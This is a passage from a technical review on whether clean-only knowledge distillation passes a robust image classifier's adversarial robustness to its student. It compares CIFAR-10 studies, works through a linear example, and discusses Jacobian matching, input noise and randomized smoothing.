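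At temperature 30, the size of the effect is harder to explain. By the approximation of Hinton and colleagues, the soft term pulls each logit towards the teacher's with a force of about α(zᵢ − vᵢ)/N, where N is the number of classes. The true-label term pulls with a force of at most 1 − α. With ten classes, the two balance when the student's correct logit is at most about 0.1 above the teacher's at α = 0.99, or 0.5 above it at α = 0.95. Such small shifts may still change many answers, because Seguin and colleagues found that the gap between the two highest logits in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 is most often close to zero. Alternatively, the training code may have weighted the two terms differently from the published formula, for example by averaging the divergence over classes. In either case, the same α need not mean the same mixture in two studies that use different temperatures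 or code.

True labels do not have this effect when the student trains on attacked images. In Maroto and colleagues' adversarial distillation method, students of a robust teacher were most robust when α was high but slightly below 1. Learning the true labels of attacked images still trains the student to make stable predictions, while learning those of clean images trains it only to be accurate.

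The α results explain much of why the 2021 study's figure was low. Shao and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues both distilled a TRADES WideResNet into MobileNetV2. The teachers were almost equally accurate and robust, and may well have been the same published model. Both teams trained for 200 epochs with the same learning rate schedule and weight decay, and used 20-step PGD. One student scored 5.97% and the other 21.69%. The main known differences are α and the temperature.

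### Temperature

Temperature has a much smaller effect, at least for the one teacher Goldblum and colleagues tested it on. With α = 1 and the ResNet18 teacher, the MobileNetV2 student reached 35.44% robust accuracy at t = 1, 38.55% at t = 10, 38.21% at t = 30, 38.5% at t = 50 and 38.65% at t = 100. Clean accuracy stayed between 76% and 79% at all five temperatures.

The flat stretch from 10 to 100 agrees with the analysis by Hinton and colleagues, in which distillation at any high temperature comes close to matching logits. Seguin and colleagues dropped the softmax and trained students, still on clean images only, to minimize the absolute differences between the two networks' logits (the L1 loss). They found that this consistently made the students more robust.

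A loss of 3 points at t = 1 is far too small to account for the result of Melis and colleagues. It also suggests that most of the gap between 21.69% and 5.97% came from α. But the size of the temperature effect may depend on the teacher. If a teacher's logits for three classes are 15, 5 and 0, the top class gets 99.995% of the probability at t = 1, and the student learns almost nothing about how the other two compare. At t = 30 the probabilities are about 43%, 31% and 26%. A teacher whose probabilities are already spread out at t = 1 passes on much of this information without a higher temperature. The adversarially trained ResNet18, with 76.54% clean accuracy, was probably such a teacher. None of the three studies varied the temperature with a confident teacher.

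### The teacher

Goldblum and colleagues kept α, the temperature and the MobileNetV2 student fixed while changing the teacher. Their two WideResNet teachers transferred less robustness than the ResNet18, although both were more robust than it. A lack of robustness in the teacher therefore cannot explain the difference.

One explanation is that a large teacher is nearly certain, and nearly always right, on the images it trained on. Its soft labels for those images then contain little beyond the true class, so distillation becomes ordinary training. The student's clean accuracy gives some support to this. The student of the adversarially trained WideResNet never saw a true label, but its 92.49% clean accuracy and 5.46% robust accuracy were close to the 92.34% and 7.96% of the ResNet18's student when the true labels had a tenth of the weight. The WideResNet itself scored only 84.41% on test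 images, so its student's extra accuracy probably came from the teacher being right much more often on the training images. This is an inference, since Goldblum and colleagues did not report how accurate or how confident their teachers were on the training set.

Low confidence at the softmax cannot be the whole explanation, because the temperature of 30 should have exposed whatever differences remained among the teacher's smaller logits. It may matter more that the teacher is right on almost every training image. To match its logits, the student must then classify all of those images correctly, including the ones it can fit only by using fragile patterns.

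Seguin and colleagues provide more direct evidence because they used clean-only distillation and tracked the teacher through its training. The highest logits of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 stayed low on most training images until very late in its 200 epochs, then rose across the whole training set. On test images, the distribution remained skewed towards low values. The epoch they took the teacher from significantly affected the student's robustness, and they settled on epoch 40, when the teacher had 74.0% clean accuracy and 41.5% robust accuracy. This gives the explanation some support but doesn't prove it, because an early teacher differs from a late one in more than confidence.

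In the same study, Seguin and colleagues tested whether the lower-ranked logits matter. They kept the teacher's highest few logits for each image and either shuffled the rest among the remaining classes or replaced them with their average. Slight changes of this kind reduced the student's robustness, and some removed it altogether. A student trained only on clean inputs therefore needs information about the wrong classes to become robust, which a true label doesn't contain.

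The confidence explanation fits the other teachers less well. The student distilled from the TRADES WideResNet stayed within a point of its teacher's clean accuracy, so it did not turn into an ordinary classifier. Yet it lost most of the teacher's robustness. It may have been too small to copy the WideResNet well.

The 2026 result is even harder to explain this way. The teacher's accuracies at 8/255 match those of a CNN7 that Melis and colleagues trained for 240 epochs, long enough for the late rise in confidence that Seguin and colleagues saw in a different network. But its student had almost no robustness and reached only 81.32% clean accuracy, close to the teacher's 78.95%. A student with the same architecture reached 89.89% when distilled from the 2/255 teacher. If the 8/255 teacher's outputs had in effect been true labels, its student should have come close to that figure.

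Researchers have studied teacher confidence more closely in adversarial distillation, where the student trains on attacked images. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) distilled several robust teachers into a ResNet-18. A teacher with 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack produced a student with 44.07%, while a teacher with 56.94% produced one with 52.21%. The teachers that produced less robust students had lower entropy, meaning their probabilities were concentrated on fewer classes. When Lee and Chung mixed true labels into the outputs of a teacher that had produced a more robust student, the student's predictions under attack varied more from one training set to another, and the variation grew with the share of true labels. In 2026, they compared two teachers on the images that small students cannot learn to classify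 robustly. The teachers' average entropies were 0.059 and 1.882, out of a maximum of 2.303 for ten classes. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 40.68% under AutoAttack with the confident teacher and 50.59% with the uncertain one. Lee and Chung also proved, in a simplified model, that a confident teacher's labels give almost exactly the same gradients as hard labels. In adversarial distillation, a student with near-hard labels still ends up around 40% robust, because training on attacked images with hard labels is adversarial training. In clean-only distillation, near-hard labels amount to ordinary training, which gives no robustness at 8/255. If the effect carries over to clean-only distillation, it should be much larger, but these experiments did not test that.

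### The attack

The 2019 figures are upper limits from PGD alone, and the question is how far AutoAttack would lower them.

Students trained on attacked images lose little robust accuracy when the test changes from PGD to AutoAttack. In the 2026 comparison by Lee and Chung, switching from 20-step PGD to AutoAttack lowered average robust accuracy by 1.8 points with the confident teacher and 4.4 points with the uncertain one. Networks that have never trained on attacked images can lose much more. Shao and colleagues tested an ordinary vision transformer on ImageNet at a radius of 0.003, and its robust accuracy fell from 24.6% under 40-step PGD to 6.0% under AutoAttack. A clean-only student might behave like either kind of network. If the 40.13% student lost 4.4 points, it would have about 36% left, but if it lost the same proportion as the transformer, it would have about 10%. These figures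 are only illustrations, but they show that the student's accuracy under AutoAttack is very uncertain when only its PGD result is known.

Seguin and colleagues came closest to rerunning the 2019 experiment. They distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 using only clean training images, as Goldblum and colleagues had done for the 40.13% student. They tested their models with the first two attacks in AutoAttack, one of which uses the loss designed to withstand rescaled logits. For a few models they also ran the full set and a further attack, with similar results. They report that some robustness transferred, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain all of the 2019 effect. However, the L1 loss and the early teacher may have produced better students than the 2019 settings would have.

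The choice of attack also cannot explain all of the low results, because the WideResNet student's 5.46% and the 5.97% reported by Shao and colleagues both came from 20-step PGD. Melis and colleagues give only an AutoAttack figure for the 2026 student, 0.52%, so its accuracy under PGD could have been higher.

### Runs that would separate the causes

Researchers have varied two of the settings in the comparison table, α and the temperature, one at a time. Changing α had a large effect and changing the temperature had a small one, but both experiments used the same small teacher. The 2019 study also varied the student's architecture and the image augmentation, each alone. MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 students of the same ResNet18 teacher differed by only 2 points, and augmentation had a moderate effect.

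The causes of the remaining variation have not been separated. The WideResNet and ResNet18 teachers differ in size, accuracy and probably confidence. The 2026 experiment differs from the 2019 one in teacher, architecture, temperature, optimiser, weight decay and attack. Any of these differences, alone or combined, could explain its result.

A few runs could separate these explanations. The natural baseline is the 2019 ResNet18-to-ResNet18 experiment, with α = 1 and t = 30. Every student should be tested against both PGD and AutoAttack, which requires no extra training. Training the same architecture without a teacher would show how much of a student's robustness does not come from the teacher.

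| Change to the baseline | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|
| None, but with AutoAttack added | Accuracy far below 40% under AutoAttack, though not under PGD |
| Teacher from a late epoch instead of an early one | Clean accuracy rises towards that of an ordinary network while robustness falls |
| Temperature 1 instead of 30 | Robustness falls sharply, but only with the late teacher |
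| Adam without weight decay | Robustness falls while clean accuracy stays near the teacher's |
| CNN7 as both teacher and student | Robustness falls under the 2019 training recipe as well |

The causes may interact, and the third row already depends on this, so changing one setting at a time might miss some of them. Trying every combination of teacher epoch, temperature, optimiser and architecture takes 16 students, or 48 with three random seeds each. At the roughly five hours per student that Goldblum and colleagues measured for MobileNetV2, training all 48 would take about ten days on one 2019 graphics card, plus the time to train the teachers. Recording each teacher's accuracy and average entropy on the training images would also help, since the confidence explanation depends on both. The most informative single run is the baseline with AutoAttack added, which needs one teacher and one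 student because Goldblum and colleagues have published their code.

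## Why agreement on clean inputs does not settle behaviour near them

The clean-only distillation loss has no term for the ball around each training image. Let h(x) be the difference between the student's output and the teacher's. Shao and colleagues show formally that a perfect student has h(x) = 0 at every training image, but the derivative of h there is unconstrained, so h can grow as soon as x moves away from the image. The student's answer can then change inside a ball where the teacher's stays the same.

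The loss therefore has many minima, some robust and some not. If the two networks share an architecture, the teacher's weights are one of these minima. Where training ends up depends on the data and the training procedure. A linear example small enough to solve by hand shows how.

### A student that copies every output and loses the robustness

Suppose each input has 101 features and a label y that is either +1 or −1. The first feature, x₁, equals y. The other 100 are weak features, each equal to 0.1y. The teacher's logit is 2x₁, so it does not depend on the weak features. The teacher predicts +1 when the logit is positive and −1 when it is negative.

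An ℓ∞ attacker may change each feature by up to 0.2. Against a linear model, the best attack moves every feature by the full 0.2 in the harmful direction, which costs the model 0.2 times the absolute value of that feature's weight. A model whose clean logit is 2y starts with a margin of 2, so under attack it keeps

margin = 2 − 0.2 · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₀₁|)

The teacher's absolute weights sum to 2, which leaves a margin of 1.6.

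The student is also linear. It starts from zero weights and learns by gradient descent on the squared difference between its logit and the teacher's. Every input is either u = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) or −u, so every gradient is a multiple of u, and the student's weights are always c·u for some number c. Its logit at u is c · (1² + 100 × 0.1²) = 2c. This equals the teacher's logit of 2 when c = 1, so training ends with a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0.1 on each weak feature.

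This student matches the teacher's output exactly on every clean input, including any test input from the same source, so its distillation loss is zero. But its absolute weights sum to 11, so an attack that changes each feature by 0.2 can lower its margin by 2.2, from 2 to −0.2. The attack lowers x₁ from 1 to 0.8 and each weak feature from 0.1 to −0.1. The student then gives the wrong answer, while the teacher's logit falls only to 1.6.

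With a single weak feature instead of 100, the same procedure gives a robust student, with weights of about 1.98 and 0.20 and a margin of about 1.56. The margin falls to 1.27 with 10 weak features, 0.4 with 50 and exactly zero with 80. Above 80, the student fails on every input under attack. The teacher, loss and training procedure are the same in every case, and only the redundancy of the data changes. Each extra weak feature is another way to produce the same output, and gradient descent uses all of them in proportion to their size.

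More clean data of the same kind would not help, because the student already agrees with the teacher on all of it. The student would need inputs in which the weak features vary separately from x₁.

### How the training procedure selects the student

Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, showed that a linear student whose weights start at zero converges to the minimum where its weights are the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the training inputs. This projection is the part of the teacher that can be learned from those inputs. If there are at least as many inputs as features, the student recovers the teacher exactly and is therefore equally robust. The theorem assumes that the inputs come from a distribution with a density, which rules out features that exactly copy one another. The example above does not meet this assumption because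 all its inputs lie on one line, so adding inputs after the first gives the student no new information about the teacher.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 3,072 values per image, so by this theorem a linear student could copy a linear teacher completely. Deep networks have far more freedom. A ResNet18 has about 11.2 million weights but at most 500,000 teacher outputs to match on the training images. Crops and flips add more outputs, but for closely related images, so this count is only a rough guide.

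The starting weights matter too. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the theorem to students that do not start from zero. Training closes the gap between student and teacher only within the span of the data, so any part of the starting weights outside that span stays unchanged. The table applies this to the example with 100 weak features and also changes the optimiser. All four students match the teacher perfectly on clean inputs.

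| How the student trains | Weight on x₁ | Weight on each weak feature | Sum of absolute weights | Margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from zero | 1 | 0.1 | 11 | −0.2 |
| Gradient descent from halfway to the teacher | 1.5 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Coordinate descent from zero | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Adam from zero | 0.18 | 0.18 | 18.4 | −1.7 |

Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Here that is always the weight on x₁, so the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. In this example the gradients differ only by a constant factor, so all 101 weights grow at the same rate and the student relies on the weak features even more.

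*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) revisits a result that explains the first and third rows. Among linear classifiers with the same clean margin, the most robust one has the smallest weights, but the measure of size that matters depends on the attack. For ℓ∞ attacks it is the sum of the absolute weights, and for ℓ2 attacks it is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Coordinate descent leads to weights that are small by the first measure, and gradient descent to weights that are small by the second. The paper states this for classifiers trained on hard labels, and the distillation example behaves the same way. Against an ℓ2 attack, the student trained by gradient descent is more robust than its teacher. Changing its answer takes a perturbation of length 1.41, compared with 1 for the teacher.

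Melis and colleagues used Adam without weight decay to train the student that scored 0.52%. That student is a seven-layer network, not a linear model, so the last row of the table cannot explain its score, but it does give a reason to test the optimiser. Weight decay would not have helped the student in the first row, because it pulls weights towards the smallest ℓ2 length, which that student already has. It would also slowly remove the initial advantage of the student in the second row.

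Photographs are less extreme than the example. Their pixels vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others, and gradient descent learns the high-variance directions faster. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) derived the rates for linear regression in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*. After training for time t, a model has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the weight along a direction, where λ measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. A distilled student learns the product of its own fraction and its teacher's. If both train until t = 100, both learn essentially all of the weight along a direction with λ = 1, but along one with λ = 0.01 the teacher learns 63% and the student 40%.

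Even when the data could in principle determine every weight, a student trained for a finite time differs from its teacher most in the directions where clean images vary least. An attacker can perturb the image in those directions as easily as in any other. The theorem does not determine whether this difference helps or harms robustness, because that depends on the teacher's weights in those directions.

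*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a nonlinear counterpart to the worked example. It studies networks with one hidden layer on data that form k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. A network with one hidden neuron for each cluster can withstand ℓ2 perturbations with a length proportional to √d. Gradient descent on the two class labels does not find this network. Each hidden neuron instead learns an average of the cluster centres, and the resulting network fails at a radius proportional to √(d/k), because an input from one cluster matches only one of the centres in the average, while a perturbation can push against all of them at once. With 100 clusters, this radius is ten times smaller than the robust network's, up to constants.

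Li and colleagues then labelled each training point with its cluster instead of its class. Ordinary training on these finer labels, without adversarial examples, gave a network with the best possible order of robustness. Clean-only distillation might therefore transfer some robustness, since a teacher's soft labels are also finer than class labels. This fits the finding of Seguin and colleagues that students lose robustness when the teacher's lower-ranked logits are scrambled. But the cluster labels identify exactly the features that a robust network needs, and a teacher's class probabilities may not.

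### Slope and curvature around a clean image

In the linear example, the student fails only because its slope is wrong. A network's loss also bends inside the ball. The bound that Shao and colleagues proved, given in words earlier, covers both effects. In full, for any student, any teacher and any perturbation δ of size at most ε, it is:

|L(S(x + δ), y) − L(T(x + δ), y)| ≤ γₛ + γₜ + L(S(x), y) + L(T(x), y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(S(x), y) − ∇ₓL(T(x), y)‖

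L is the cross-entropy loss. The two γ terms are linearity errors, one for the student and one for the teacher. A network's linearity error is the largest gap, anywhere in the ball, between its true loss and the straight-line prediction from its value and gradient at x:

γ = max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)|

The proof is short. Each network's loss at x + δ is its loss at x, plus a slope term, plus a remainder no larger than γ. Subtracting one network's expression from the other's and bounding each piece separately gives the result.

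The table adds linearity errors, clean losses and an adversarially distilled student to the gradient gaps that Shao and colleagues measured for their MobileNetV2 networks. That student's training also gave equal weight to the true labels and the teacher's outputs. The last column comes from the full CIFAR-10 test set, and the others come from 1,000 of its images.

| Student | Gradient gap to the teacher | Linearity error, 4/255 | Linearity error, 8/255 | Clean loss | Robust accuracy, 8/255 (%) |
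|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.099 | 12.413 | 21.691 | 0.364 | 0.00 |
| Clean-only distillation | 1.958 | 5.960 | 10.286 | 0.218 | 5.97 |
| Adversarial distillation | 0.569 | 1.326 | 3.034 | 0.261 | 20.73 |

Clean-only distillation moved the student about 61% of the way from ordinary training to adversarial distillation in both the gradient gap and the linearity error at 8/255, but only 29% of the way in robust accuracy. An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the attack fails everywhere in the ball, so a loss that is half as steep and half as curved can still leave most images vulnerable.

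The clean-only student had the lowest clean loss of the three, so its weakness came from the terms of the bound that its training did not address. The largest of these was the linearity error, which contributed 10.3. Shao and colleagues measured the gradient gap as an ℓ2 length, and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of at most about 1.74, so the gradient gap adds at most 3.4 to the bound. A student with exactly the right gradient at each image could still make errors further out in the ball. However, when Shao and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's gradients, the linearity error also fell.

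The bound explains the failure better than it predicts robustness. With ten classes, a loss above ln 10, about 2.3, means a wrong answer, so a bound that allows a gap of more than 10 rules out nothing. Even for the student from adversarial distillation, the linearity error alone is above 2.3. The bound is also loose because it adds the two clean losses when their difference would have been enough. For a student identical to its teacher, the true gap is zero, but the bound is still twice the teacher's linearity error plus twice its clean loss.

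### Behaviour that does carry over

Matching a teacher's outputs can also give a student behaviour that its own training images don't display. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, then distilled it into a ResNet18 that saw only ordinary crops and flips. The teacher gave the same answer before and after a colour change on 92.5% of the validation images, and a ResNet18 trained without a teacher did so on 71.3%. The distilled student reached 82.1%, about half of the way. Students of a teacher without colour training scored considerably lower, so the gain came from this particular teacher.

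In the same study, Ojha and colleagues made adversarial images that fooled the ResNet50 teacher and tested them on ResNet18 networks. The images fooled an independently trained ResNet18 44.2% of the time and distilled ones 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar experiment with another pair of networks, images made to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independently trained students about equally often. When the teacher was a vision transformer and the student a ResNet18, distillation did not make the student more vulnerable to the teacher's adversarial images.

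These results agree with the partial shift in the gradient measurements and are evidence that clean outputs carry some information about nearby inputs. But colour may be an easier case than adversarial robustness. ImageNet photographs already vary in lighting and colour, so the teacher's outputs on them partly show how it handles such changes. An adversarial perturbation is chosen to harm one network, and ordinary photographs may contain little variation of that kind. The gain of 4 to 8 points in shared mistakes is also far smaller than a shared decision boundary would produce.

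Another measurement shows that models agree less on inputs far from the data. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), a study of how closely an attacker can copy a model by training on its outputs, compares the models from ten runs of the same training on the same data. They agreed on 93.4% of test inputs when all the sources of randomness differed between runs. On uniformly random inputs, agreement was between 59.0% and 65.7%, depending on which sources were held fixed. Random noise is much further from the data than an adversarial example, so these numbers only illustrate the general pattern that training constrains models more where there is data than elsewhere.

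### Students that do not match their teachers even on clean data

The argument so far assumes that the student matches the teacher on clean images, but in practice it often doesn't. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* separates two explanations for this low fidelity. The first is identifiability, where the training images are too few or too similar to distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. The second is optimization, where training fails to find a student that matches the teacher even on the training images. The paper's main experiments all trained the student on the teacher's outputs, without true labels.

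In one small case, the only obstacle to matching the teacher was having too few inputs to determine its function. The teacher was LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, trained on 200 images of handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture, trained on all 60,000 MNIST images and enough additional images of handwritten characters, agreed with it on over 99% of test images.

Larger networks did not behave this way. When a ResNet-56 was distilled into an identical ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, test agreement between the two stayed below 80%, even with many extra synthetic images. The extra images improved test agreement but made the teacher harder to match in training, and agreement on the training set fell to 95% with 50,000 of them.

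The optimization problem was clearest with a smaller network, ResNet-20, again distilled into its own architecture. The student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of the *training* images after 300 epochs and on 83.3% after 5,000, although the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement. Switching from SGD to Adam lowered agreement. When the student started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights, it still reached a poor solution if at most a quarter of the mixture came from the teacher. With 37.5% from the teacher, agreement rose to nearly 100%. This resembles the linear student that started halfway to its teacher, except that here the starting point also determined whether training could match the teacher's outputs. Starting from the teacher's initial weights did not help (77.1% test agreement, against 77.2% from a new random start).

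Later work has mostly confirmed the gap but disputed its meaning. Nagarajan and colleagues found a systematic pattern in more than 20 image and text settings. Students exaggerated their teachers' confidence levels, most often by being even less sure on inputs where the teacher was unsure. They argue that this can improve a student's accuracy. With a robust teacher, whose two highest logits are often close together, it could be less desirable because a less confident student would have an even smaller margin. This is only a possibility, since their teachers were ordinary networks.

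*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that distilling a ResNet50 into a ResNet18 on ImageNet, with 90% of the weight on the teacher, reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two networks' probabilities from 0.260 to 0.106. But the student's top answer still differed from the teacher's on 23.5% of images, compared with 26.4% for a ResNet18 trained without a teacher. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that closer agreement goes with larger accuracy gains on small datasets, but that agreement never reached 100%. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) concludes that a retained test score should not be the default evidence that distillation worked.

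Some of the failures with robust teachers happened at least partly because the students did not fit their teachers well, as the clean accuracies of the adversarially trained WideResNets' students show. The 2026 student of Melis and colleagues is harder to classify, because its clean accuracy was close to its teacher's, but two networks can have similar accuracy and make quite different mistakes.

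*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (Lamb, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) offers a measure that could tell the two kinds of failure apart. An image is an adversarial disagreement example if student and teacher give it the same class but disagree on some perturbed version of it within the radius. Images on which the networks already disagree do not count, so a high rate of such examples points to a failure near the images, not a poor fit at the images themselves. In the paper's illustration, a robust teacher and its conventionally distilled student both classify an MNIST digit as a 3 with similar, high confidence, but there is a perturbed version within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 that the teacher still classifies as a 3 and the student as an 8.

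Lamb and colleagues also define a stricter standard. A student is an (ε, δ)-faithful imitator of its teacher around an image if their class probabilities each differ by at most δ everywhere within radius ε of it. A distillation loss of zero guarantees this only for ε = 0, at the training images. For larger radii, they search for the largest difference with PGD, which gives a lower bound on δ, and prove an upper bound using a linear approximation of both networks.

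## Adding information about slopes: augmentation, random noise and input gradients

The student in the linear example matched the teacher on every clean input but did not gain its robustness, because the weak features never varied separately from x₁ in its inputs. Similarly, a student trained on photographs learns the teacher's answer at each image, but not how that answer changes as the image changes. Researchers have tried to supply this missing information with altered images, random noise and the teacher's gradients, all without attacking the student.

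### Altered images

Each flipped or cropped copy of a photograph gives the student another input on which to match its teacher. Goldblum and colleagues measured how much this helps by distilling a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of augmentation, at α = 1.

| Augmentation | Robust accuracy, 8/255 (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.05 | 75.76 |
| Flips only | 35.39 | 76.24 |
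| Crops only | 37.31 | 76.31 |
| Flips and crops | 38.21 | 76.86 |
| Adversarial examples made against the teacher | 38.33 | 76.76 |

The teacher here was almost certainly the adversarially trained ResNet18, although the paper's caption names a WideResNet. The row for flips and crops is identical to the result with the ResNet18, and the WideResNet's student was far less robust.

Flips and crops together added 6 points of robust accuracy. Even without them, the student kept 72% of its teacher's 44.46% robust accuracy, so most of the transfer in this experiment did not depend on augmentation. Adversarial examples made against the teacher added only 0.12 points, or 12 of the 10,000 test images, slowed training considerably, and meant that training no longer used only clean inputs. An attack on the teacher finds images on which the teacher fails, which are not necessarily the images on which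 teacher and student disagree.

FunMatch, a distillation recipe by Beyer and colleagues, is based on heavier augmentation. It gives the teacher and student exactly the same altered image, uses no true labels and benefits from very long training. *AdvFunMatch* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) states that FunMatch fails to transfer adversarial robustness, but it gives no accuracy for a student trained with FunMatch alone. To support its claim that ordinary distillation struggles to transfer robustness, it cites Carlini and Wagner's study of defensive distillation, in which the teacher was not robust either. It is therefore unknown how robust a student would be if it were trained with FunMatch from a robust teacher.

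Wu and colleagues changed FunMatch by adding a search for the point x̃, within the ball around each image, where the two networks' outputs differ most. Their loss is:

(1 − λ) · KL(T(x), S(x)) + λ · KL(T(x̃), S(x̃)), with λ = 0.9

This is a form of adversarial distillation, since PGD finds x̃, but it helps to show which extra points are useful. The teacher was a WideResNet with 67.31% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the student was a ResNet-18. The student reached 48.99% under AutoAttack when the points came from a 10-step attack on the student, and 52.53% when they came from a 10-step search for the largest disagreement between the two networks. The teacher labelled the perturbed image in both cases. A 2-step search gave 51.47% with the gradients of both networks and 44.81% without the teacher's.

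Strong augmentation became useful once the student also matched its teacher on perturbed images. The table shows the effect of adding AutoAugment, a set of stronger image transformations, to flips and crops for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | AutoAttack, flips and crops (%) | AutoAttack, with AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on hard labels | 46.25 | 46.42 |
| Adversarial distillation | 49.18 | 50.50 |
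| RSLAD | 49.03 | 52.29 |
| AdvFunMatch | 52.40 | 55.40 |

The gain was almost zero with hard labels and about 1 to 3 points with a teacher's soft labels. Wu and colleagues suggest that hard labels make a network overconfident on heavily altered images, whereas a teacher's outputs give a suitable label for any input. But every row uses perturbed images, so the table gives no reason to expect augmentation to make up for their absence.

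### What random noise adds to the loss

Flips and crops change an image only in ways that photographs already vary. Random noise changes every pixel independently, including in directions along which clean images hardly differ. The noise doesn't depend on the teacher or the student, so it isn't adversarial.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2018), in *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching*, showed that matching outputs on noisy images also matches slopes. The Jacobian of a network is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. For CIFAR-10 it has 10 rows of 3,072 numbers. Let Dᵢ = Tᵢ − Sᵢ be the gap between teacher and student on output i, and let z be a vector of independent random numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For small σ, the gap at the noisy image is approximately:

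Dᵢ(x + σz) ≈ Dᵢ(x) + σ z·∇Dᵢ(x)

Squaring this gives three terms:

Dᵢ(x)² + 2σ Dᵢ(x) z·∇Dᵢ(x) + σ² (z·∇Dᵢ(x))²

The middle term averages to zero, because z is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. The average of (z·∇Dᵢ)² is the squared length of ∇Dᵢ, because the entries of z are independent and have variance 1. Adding up the outputs gives the result:

E Σᵢ (Tᵢ(x + σz) − Sᵢ(x + σz))² ≈ Σᵢ (Tᵢ(x) − Sᵢ(x))² + σ² Σᵢ ‖∇Tᵢ(x) − ∇Sᵢ(x)‖²

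The first term on the right is ordinary distillation on the clean image. The second is σ² times the squared difference between the two Jacobians, so training on noisy images penalises a student whose slopes differ from the teacher's.

This derivation omits curvature, which adds a term of the same order, σ² Dᵢ(x) times the sum of the second derivatives of Dᵢ. This term is zero when the two networks agree at x or when both are linear near x, as ReLU networks are within a small enough region.

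The linear example shows how noise removes the student's freedom. If w* stands for the teacher's weights and every feature receives noise, the average loss over the clean inputs u and −u is exactly:

(2 − w·u)² + σ² ‖w − w*‖²

Without noise, only the first term remains, and any weights with w·u = 2 make it zero, including the fragile weights that gradient descent found. The second term is zero only when the student's weights equal the teacher's. The noise also spreads the inputs over all 101 dimensions, as Phuong and Lampert's theorem requires for a linear student to recover its teacher.

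The student may still take a long time to get there. Suppose σ = 0.1 and the student trains by gradient descent in very small steps, starting from zero. It first learns the same fragile weights as before, because the clean inputs determine them much more strongly than the noise does. The gap that only the noise can close shrinks 201 times more slowly. The student resists the attack of size 0.2 once it has closed 11% of that gap, which takes about five times as long as matching the clean outputs to within 1%. With σ = 0.01, closing the gap takes a hundred times longer, because the penalty is proportional to σ².

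The same weakness is worse for images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. Random noise of that length moves the image by only about 0.031 along any direction fixed in advance, while an ℓ2 attacker can move it 55 times as far by putting the whole length into that direction. One noisy copy therefore gives very little information about the student's worst direction, and the squared loss reduces its effect further.

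*Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) raises a related objection, arguing that images lie near a low-dimensional surface, so most random directions lead away from it and provide little information. It instead uses the teacher's Jacobian to choose the direction of the perturbation, and conjectures that this matches Jacobians with far fewer samples. The objection is weaker for robustness than for clean accuracy, because an attacker can also move an image off that surface.

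Srinivas and Fleuret tested Jacobian matching mainly as a way to save data. They trained a 9-layer teacher on all of CIFAR-100, then trained a 4-layer student on varying amounts of it, using true labels and the teacher's outputs. With 5 images per class, adding the Jacobian penalty raised the student's clean accuracy from 26.97% to 33.39%. With all 500 images per class, it lowered accuracy from 56.65% to 54.57%. They did not test adversarial robustness. In separate experiments with deeper networks, the optimiser could not reduce the Jacobian penalty, and they suspect this was because second-order gradients vanish across many layers.

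### Noise and certified robustness

Training on noisy images is better suited to randomized smoothing, a method that makes a classifier provably robust in the ℓ2 norm. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the class that the underlying network predicts most often. Suppose the network predicts the correct class with probability p₁ under this noise, and its most common wrong class with probability p₂. If p₁ is larger, the smoothed classifier's answer cannot change within the radius:

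R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. Because the probabilities are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022), in *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer*, used noise to transfer this kind of robustness. Their method, Certified Robustness Transfer (CRT), adds one random noise vector to each training image, gives the noisy image to both teacher and student, and minimises the ℓ2 distance between their class probabilities. It uses neither true labels nor adversarial examples. The student's average probability for the correct class under noise equals the teacher's minus the average gap between them, so if the gap is small and the teacher has a large certified radius, the student should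 have one too.

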